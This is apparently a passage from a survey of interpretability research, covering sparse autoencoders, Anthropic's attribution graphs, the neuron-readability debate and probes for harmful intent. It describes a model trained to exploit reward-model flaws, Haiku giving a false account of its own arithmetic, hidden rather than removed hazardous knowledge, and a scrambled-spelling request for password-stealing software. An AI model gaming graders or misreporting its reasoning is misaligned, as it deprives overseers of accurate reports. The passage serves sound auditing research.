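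Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this, though they at first seem to contradict it. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was switched off. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random latents. They traced the lack of matches to the dominant direction described earlier. A dictionary can build that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination differs from run to run. The latents involved were only about 1% of the dictionary, so they would have had little effect on the large random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues compared.

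After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. The alarming result therefore had a specific cause and a simple fix. Across the whole dictionary, however, the share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. An auditor reading one such dictionary would still see many entries that a second run would not have produced.

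### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues ran their shuffled-weights control on a one-layer model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar controls on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, sparse autoencoders trained on the randomized models had automated label scores and reconstruction measures close to those for the trained models. The researchers suggest that text itself is a mixture of many rare components, and that even a random network preserves some of this structure.

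As in the earlier control, the random models' latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. This suggests that dictionaries do capture something learned in training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the control by keeping the model real and making the dictionary partly random. In one version they fixed every latent's direction at random and let only the encoder learn. In another they fixed the encoder weights instead. In the loosest version the directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. The baselines scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries:

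| Test | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The loosest version is less random than it sounds, because a direction could keep 0.8 of its length along its random starting point and still have 0.6 along any new direction learned in training. Even so, a test that barely separates these dictionaries from fully trained ones cannot show that the trained ones have found the model's features.

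The same researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a related design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. When some features were far rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs, including Matryoshka, recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, but a safety team would often be looking for rare ones.

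*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The reconstructions were essentially perfect, but no run recovered the features. The dictionaries had 10 to 28 times as many latents active at once as there were features present, so a careful researcher might have noticed a problem, but not from the reconstruction error alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that when features tend to occur together and there are spare latents, several different dictionaries can fit the same data. Correcting shrinkage does not determine which one is right.

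The researchers built the data for these artificial tests from a clean dictionary, and most methods failed to find it. The same failures in a real language model therefore don't show that the model lacks a clean dictionary. Good reconstructions and readable latents don't show that it has one either, since both can appear when a dictionary contains few of the true features. TopK's near-perfect score in the easy case is the best sign here that a better method could make a large difference, but its 43% in the harder case shows that this advantage can shrink sharply when features are as unevenly distributed as they seem to be in real models.

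## What do attribution graphs reveal about how a model computes an answer?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point in the network. Even a perfect one would list what the model represents there without showing how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

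### Building a replacement for the neurons

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block of neurons that processes the information at each position in the text. The heads and the neurons both read from a running total of activations and add their results to it. The neurons are hard to trace through because many of them respond to unrelated things, and because a neuron's output is not proportional to its input, so researchers cannot simply add up the effects of the input's parts.

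A transcoder is a substitute for this block. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input instead of reproducing one set of activations. Its latents therefore replace the block's neurons. Only a few latents are active at a time, and their meanings are easier to label than those of the neurons.

Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the activations at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. The prediction for the block in layer ℓ is

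ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ

Here a(k) lists the activations of the latents in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions those latents write into layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

Attribution graphs are shorter when each transcoder latent can write to many layers. When the researchers gave each layer a separate transcoder, the graph for a prompt about capital cities contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in the first layer, and the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the simpler graph may be less accurate. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the real model does this, the cross-layer graph omits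 it.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for every block of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, and its top prediction for the next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder.

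The replacement disagrees with the original model too often to be a good guide to it, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original, record how far off each reconstruction is, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, fixed at the original's values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

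### Drawing the graph and checking it

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one latent on another is simple arithmetic:

influence of s on t = activation of s × (direction that s writes · encoder weights of t)

Suppose a Dallas latent has an activation of 2 and writes the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), and a later Texas latent has encoder weights (1, 0, 0.5). The dot product is 0.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.1, so Dallas contributes 2.2 to the Texas latent's score. If a "state" latent adds 0.5 and an error node adds 0.3, the total is 3.0. The graph then accounts for the whole score, but a tenth of it comes from a source that nobody can interpret. (When the two latents are at different positions in the text, the calculation also includes what the attention heads do to the signal on the way.)

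Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group latents by hand into "supernodes". For example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. If the model is writing an acronym, only the first letter matters, so the three can be treated as one. The researchers tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

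An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a group of latents in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But they usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect.

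### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph had one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

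Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas latents but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but not the Texas latents. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

For a harder test, the researchers drew a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California latents. When they suppressed the Texas group on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the California group, the model answered "Sacramento".

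Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is to be expected. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a latent's direct effect on the next one follows almost automatically from the arithmetic that produced the connection. Effects further along, especially on the model's final answer, are more informative. The switch to Sacramento is therefore good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate "Texas" step, since a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

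A commenter in the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE* was less impressed by another swap, in which the researchers replaced Texas with China. They had to multiply the China latents by 8 and the Texas latents by −2. The commenter argued that setting the Texas latents to zero should have been enough if the latents separated the two concepts cleanly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they often need such strong interventions, and suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism. The objection doesn't refute the Texas step, but it weakens the claim that the graph has isolated it. A very strong intervention can also put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself.

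### Rhymes, sums and invented facts

In another experiment, the researchers asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

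Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Changing these latents at other positions had no effect on the final word. The "rabbit" latents also promoted the earlier word "like", which allowed the comparison with a starving rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end on the chosen word 70% of the time. However, the team found latents for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Either the transcoder lacked latents for the other plans, or the model doesn't always plan.

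Haiku described its own arithmetic incorrectly. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. But when asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A company that asks its model how it reached a decision could be misled in the same way.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism behind some invented facts. In conversations, latents for "can't answer" are active by default, and latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers increased the activity of the "known answer" latents, Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person, most often chess. The mechanism also failed without intervention when Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one he did not write.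 Its "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer.

The case closest to a safety audit used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training. Latents for those flaws were active in every conversation, even when the flaws were irrelevant. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. But the graph showed that most of the influence towards chocolate came from ordinary cooking latents and bypassed the latents for the graders' flaws. Training had apparently built the habit into how the model handled recipes, as well as into its general goal of exploiting the graders' flaws. An auditor who found the general goal could easily have missed the separate habit.

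### How often the method works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases a biased sample and say even these capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms. The cases show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's behaviour comes from mechanisms that can be understood this well.

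Attribution graphs are hard to use on long texts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports in its limitations section that the team had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Each graph explains a single output token, and understanding one can take a researcher more than an hour. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take at least 300 hours to study if every token needed its own graph. The method works best when one word is decisive, as "Austin" is, and there may be no such word when a model reasons over several paragraphs.

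Error nodes are another obstacle, especially with unusual text. In one graph for the small model, latents supplied 80% of the input to the most important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. The rest began at error nodes. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could see latents for refusal but not what had activated them. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because attackers deliberately write prompts that look unlike ordinary text.

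A graph also leaves out inactive latents, so it is poorly suited to explaining why a model did *not* refuse a harmful request. The team found the "can't answer" mechanism only by comparing a familiar name with an unfamiliar one. Auditors need some idea of what should have happened before they can make such a comparison.

Even where the latents are present, the graph may be wrong about how they interact. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to investigate. They also disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect), but the differences grew considerably over further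 layers. Larger dictionaries seemed to make this mismatch slightly worse, even though they improved the reconstructions.

Larger dictionaries also made it harder to generalise from one graph to another. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had narrower latents. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism while having few latents in common.

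Lindsey and colleagues did not consider the method ready for safety audits. They write that it might catch a problem by luck, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that mattered. A search that found nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

### Attention and outside use

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they miss even the well-understood circuit that continues repeated patterns. When Haiku completed a second mention of "Aunt Sally", the graph showed only that it wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not how it had matched the two mentions of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could be considered a step backwards from earlier methods.

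The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it was attending to option B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that were active on correct options. They showed that these latents played a crucial role, but the rest of their explanation was conjecture.

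Attention depends on a match between the information sought at one position and the information available at another, so one remedy is to attribute it to pairs of latents. With about a hundred active latents at each position, any two positions have around 10,000 possible pairs, and a pair's effect may differ between attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues considered attention one of the most important problems for future work. In preliminary notes that Anthropic published in July 2025, Olah used features to revisit the company's older mathematical account of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

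Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the Haiku experiments because the company does not release the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models instead. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with the group Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. Users can also test a graph by setting latents to any value they choose and seeing how the model's output changes.

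Making an attribution graph requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for the smallest Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours. A university group could afford the first and perhaps the second, and sharing trained transcoders spreads the cost. The human labour is harder to share because every new prompt needs a new graph.

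Earlier studies using other methods also give the findings some independent support. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in other models and found that addition there, too, relies on a collection of rough rules that combine to give the right answer. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find latents for known and unknown people, and showed that these affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. Agreement between different methods makes it less likely that the mechanisms are artefacts of the transcoder, but it does not show that the details of any one graph are right.

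### Rigour and scale

Optimists emphasize that researchers found multi-step mechanisms in a commercial model and changed its answers in predicted ways. Before these papers, optimists had reason to fear that readable circuits existed only in toy networks. The planning result especially encourages them because the team had expected to find no planning, and someone testing a fixed list of hypotheses might never have checked for a rhyme represented at the line break.

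Skeptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the method leads towards a guarantee. Each graph covers one prompt, and the published diagrams come from the minority of attempts that succeeded, after pruning and grouping by hand. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), describes circuit tracing as an approach that gives up some rigour to work on the most advanced models. Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, supports the ambitious aim and does not mean this as a dismissal, but he wants stricter tests, in which researchers disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether their simplified diagrams were sufficient in this sense, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that only register that a prompt is about mathematics.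 The Dallas experiments show that the Texas step matters to the answer, but not that the steps in the diagram are enough to produce it.

Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about what the latents are. A commenter on Google DeepMind's March 2025 post about its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders praised the circuit-tracing papers for their tools and for the researchers' willingness to adjust the latents by hand. The commenter took this as a sign that researchers were giving up on the idea that such methods uncover a "true basis", a single correct set of features. The commenter saw dictionaries as similar to other clustering methods, useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for listing what a model contains. Sam Marks, who helped build the model that exploited its graders, largely agreed. He had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and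 approximate interpretability should be useful already. He conceded that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had more reason to be disappointed.

The comment describes the work in these papers more accurately than its aims. Ameisen and colleagues say their "North Star" is still a set of interpretable units whose connections hold on every prompt, and that their graphs fall short of this goal. They tried to read such connections directly from the transcoder's weights. This worked well for arithmetic, but elsewhere many of the strongest connections were between latents that were never active together, so those connections had no effect on the model. They also expected better units than cross-layer transcoders to be found.

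If the latents are only a convenient way of dividing up the computation, a safety team has less reason to train them when something that takes less compute would do. Ameisen and colleagues compared their latents with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and the latents did substantially better on every measure. Even so, they expected graphs made from raw neurons, which require no dictionary, to yield plenty of interesting insights.

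## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers built dictionaries and transcoders because they had concluded that a model's individual neurons were unreadable. In 2026 several groups reopened the question. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder latents do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

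In October Nick Cammarata made the much bolder claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons have one main job and that the field had largely misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was arguing against his own earlier work. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the best-known examples of superposition, and he started a 2023 project at OpenAI that could explain hardly any neurons. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

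The claim that individual neurons are readable matters for safety because a model's neurons, unlike a dictionary's latents, are a known, finite list, and they do the computing themselves. If people could read them all, an auditor would no longer have to worry that the list was incomplete, at least outside the attention heads.

### The cat and car neuron

One of the 2020 examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to account for this mixed response. Bricken and colleagues later cited the neuron in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, to explain why they were turning from neurons to dictionaries.

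Cammarata re-examined the images that activate this neuron for a single feature they might share. He now thinks it is a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes suppress it.

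These extra cases are better evidence for the V shape than the observation that cats and cars can both look pointed. We wouldn't expect a neuron that merely stored cats and cars to respond to a pool table. But "V shape" alone is an incomplete description. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from the same 2020 paper, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah originally thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature this way and reads it back out.

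### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then learned to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

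In the three-neuron layer from the first section, one neuron took part in representing both cats and tax law. Superposition allows that pairing simply because the two seldom appear together. Recursive generalisation implies that something connects them, or that one grew out of the other through intermediate steps. The two explanations also differ in other ways that researchers can test:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalisation |
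|---|---|---|
| What shares a neuron | Things that seldom occur together, whether or not they are related | Things that the network treats as similar |
| How a neuron gains a new meaning | It need not have any link to the old one | It grows from a meaning already there |
| What happens in a smaller network | More unrelated things share each neuron | Each neuron covers a broader category |
| What later neurons do | They read combinations of neurons to separate the meanings | They can often use the shared meaning directly |

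To test the third prediction, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to specific kinds. He did not see small networks combine unrelated things in one neuron. He also updated the architecture with other researchers' improvements for helping deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original model, but 99 to 100% were in the updated one, which had the same size and training data.

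This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of what made InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret, but it is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into about a thousand categories, so it may have had much less need to share neurons between concepts than a language model, which has to store facts about a much wider range of subjects.

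Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a language model either. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 307,200 neurons, but they all add their outputs to a running total of only 1,600 numbers at each position. Many of their output directions must therefore overlap, even if each neuron responds to only one thing. Conversely, an earlier Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways a neuron could respond to unrelated things without any superposition.

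Cammarata's approach also risks finding connections that are not there. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some base64 web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. That discovery is persuasive because base64 can be decoded in only one way, but other links depend much more on interpretation. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, invented a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and then suggested they were linked by being made in Italy. Ball meant this in support of Cammarata, but it also shows how easily a clever person can find a link after the fact. Testing the proposed link on new inputs guards against this.

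### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

The 2023 OpenAI project used a language model to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata has since returned to the same model with modern AI tools and examined a random sample of 500 neurons. He now estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

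The more widely quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger open model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but gives no separate percentages for them.

A neuron's poles are its positive and negative activations. When a neuron is active, it adds its activation *a* times a fixed direction *w* to the model's running total. In many recent models, *a* is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second number that can be positive or negative. If the gate is at 2, the neuron adds 6*w* when the second number is 3 and subtracts 6*w* when it is −3. Cammarata counts the two poles separately because they can have different functions.

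This makes "90% of poles" a weaker claim than "90% of neurons". If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons could have one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects a different model, better tools, a different unit and a different standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the debate on his blog thezvi, praised the work but warned against comparing the two figures directly. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is more direct because the model is the same, but the tools and the standard still changed.

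The change of standard could matter a great deal. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. An explanation that mentioned only the Titanic would fail to predict those activations, so it would score lower on a test of prediction. Someone asking what the neuron mainly responds to could still count it as clean. Better tools also matter. Some of this neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

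Cammarata writes that the percentage depends on how far an auditor goes into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". He included a number because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against relying on it too heavily.

### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It moved from judging whether neurons look coherent to testing whether descriptions of them predict anything. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token.

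The team first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, for example from 2 to about 2.06. The strongest activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, and the team could also describe them most precisely. But the weak activations may still matter for rare behaviours, which barely affect the average loss.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so the description "cats and cars" might well have passed an equivalent test for the V-shape neuron.

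In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This restored 73% of what they judged restorable. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which required going beyond the examples they had seen. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons, which had several unrelated functions.

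### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. Judged by the prompts alone, the neuron would seem to respond to an odd mixture of computer security and scripture. An existing automated description of when it activates did not mention John.

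Shone and Dunlap addressed several common objections to studying neurons. One is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Another is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

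The third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap partly agreed. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact. A fact could therefore be spread out and still be readable.

These results support Cammarata's view that neurons are much more useful than the field had assumed. They do not confirm his 90%, because the 1% is the share of sampled contributions in which two concepts appear together, not a share of neurons. A neuron could pass this test and still become active for many different reasons, as the "John" neuron does. This matters to a safety team because a neuron that promotes a lie is much more worrying if nobody can predict when it will be active.

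### Excitement at OpenAI, caution among interpretability researchers

Some of the warmest reactions to Cammarata's essay came from OpenAI employees. Ball thought the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Another, who posts as roon, thought that alignment could start to become a normal science. Ball was more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, which said that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about neurons and wrong about what follows. OpenAI also had a business interest in Goodfire. The two companies held talks about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

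Interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood.

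Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone could know the main job of nine out of ten parts in an engine without knowing how the engine runs. Cammarata accepts that some of his admirers have gone too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### From readable neurons to safety claims

The most direct evidence about safety comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden. They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. A safety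 team could use such results to support the most modest of the four claims, that it has found a problem.

Neurons currently give less support to the second claim, a detector with a measured error rate. The neurons in Shone and Dunlap's study generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like a dictionary's latents, they need no labels. Steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

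The new work contributes almost nothing yet toward a proved bound. A proof would have to cover a neuron's exact activation on every permitted input, including the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero. An English description that predicts the strong activations fairly well doesn't provide those exact values.

Cammarata's optimism mainly concerns the third claim, that a team has examined nearly everything in a model and found no deception. Using neurons would solve the problem of missing entries, but reading the entries would still be a problem. His audit left 2 to 4% of poles unexplained. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that share would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

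Nanda's main objection would apply even if that number fell to zero. Partly understanding each neuron is not enough to understand the model, because neurons that look harmless separately may do something harmful together. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

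Cammarata thinks understanding a whole network could be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most, because, as in a jigsaw puzzle, each piece in place limits where the others can go. He expects "deception" to turn out to be many smaller mechanisms that researchers will recognise only once they have mapped what surrounds them. This partly answers Nanda, since no one would have to check billions of pairs blindly if the connections between neurons ruled most of them out. But Cammarata calls the hope that this could be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative", and nobody has yet mapped a large language model this way.

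Such a map would also depend on the text that researchers used to make it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) noted that one of the field's original purposes was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Earlier research had found that the best explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. In the Bird Labs model, a neuron that seemed to be about cloud computing in ordinary text might also help produce the false denials, and an auditor would learn this only by studying the neuron on an enterprise customer's prompt.

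## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on useful tasks?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary's latents, or their descriptions of neurons, against one. They can instead test whether a method helps with a task that matters for other reasons. This requires comparing the method with a baseline, the simpler or less resource-intensive method people would otherwise use. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that if sparse autoencoders will ever expose something as hard to find as deception, they should already make some useful task easier.

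### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The team chose a task familiar to any company with a chatbot, detecting whether a user intends harm. A classifier had to do this from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The labels reflected the user's intent, so a request still counted as harmful if the user tricked the model into answering.

The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from different sources. Both the training and test prompts included disguised requests and harmless prompts that looked harmful, but the disguises in the main test were new to the classifiers.

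An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that these concepts had their own latents. If so, a probe restricted to a few latents should learn the concepts rather than the accidental patterns and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

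At layer 20, which gave the most reliable performance, the dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, with most of the improvement coming from the first five latents. But they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

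The dictionaries might have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on general text rather than conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap, and training new ones on chat data worked about as well.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to see whether the dictionaries were losing information. AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned dictionary. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 comparisons instead of once in 1,000.

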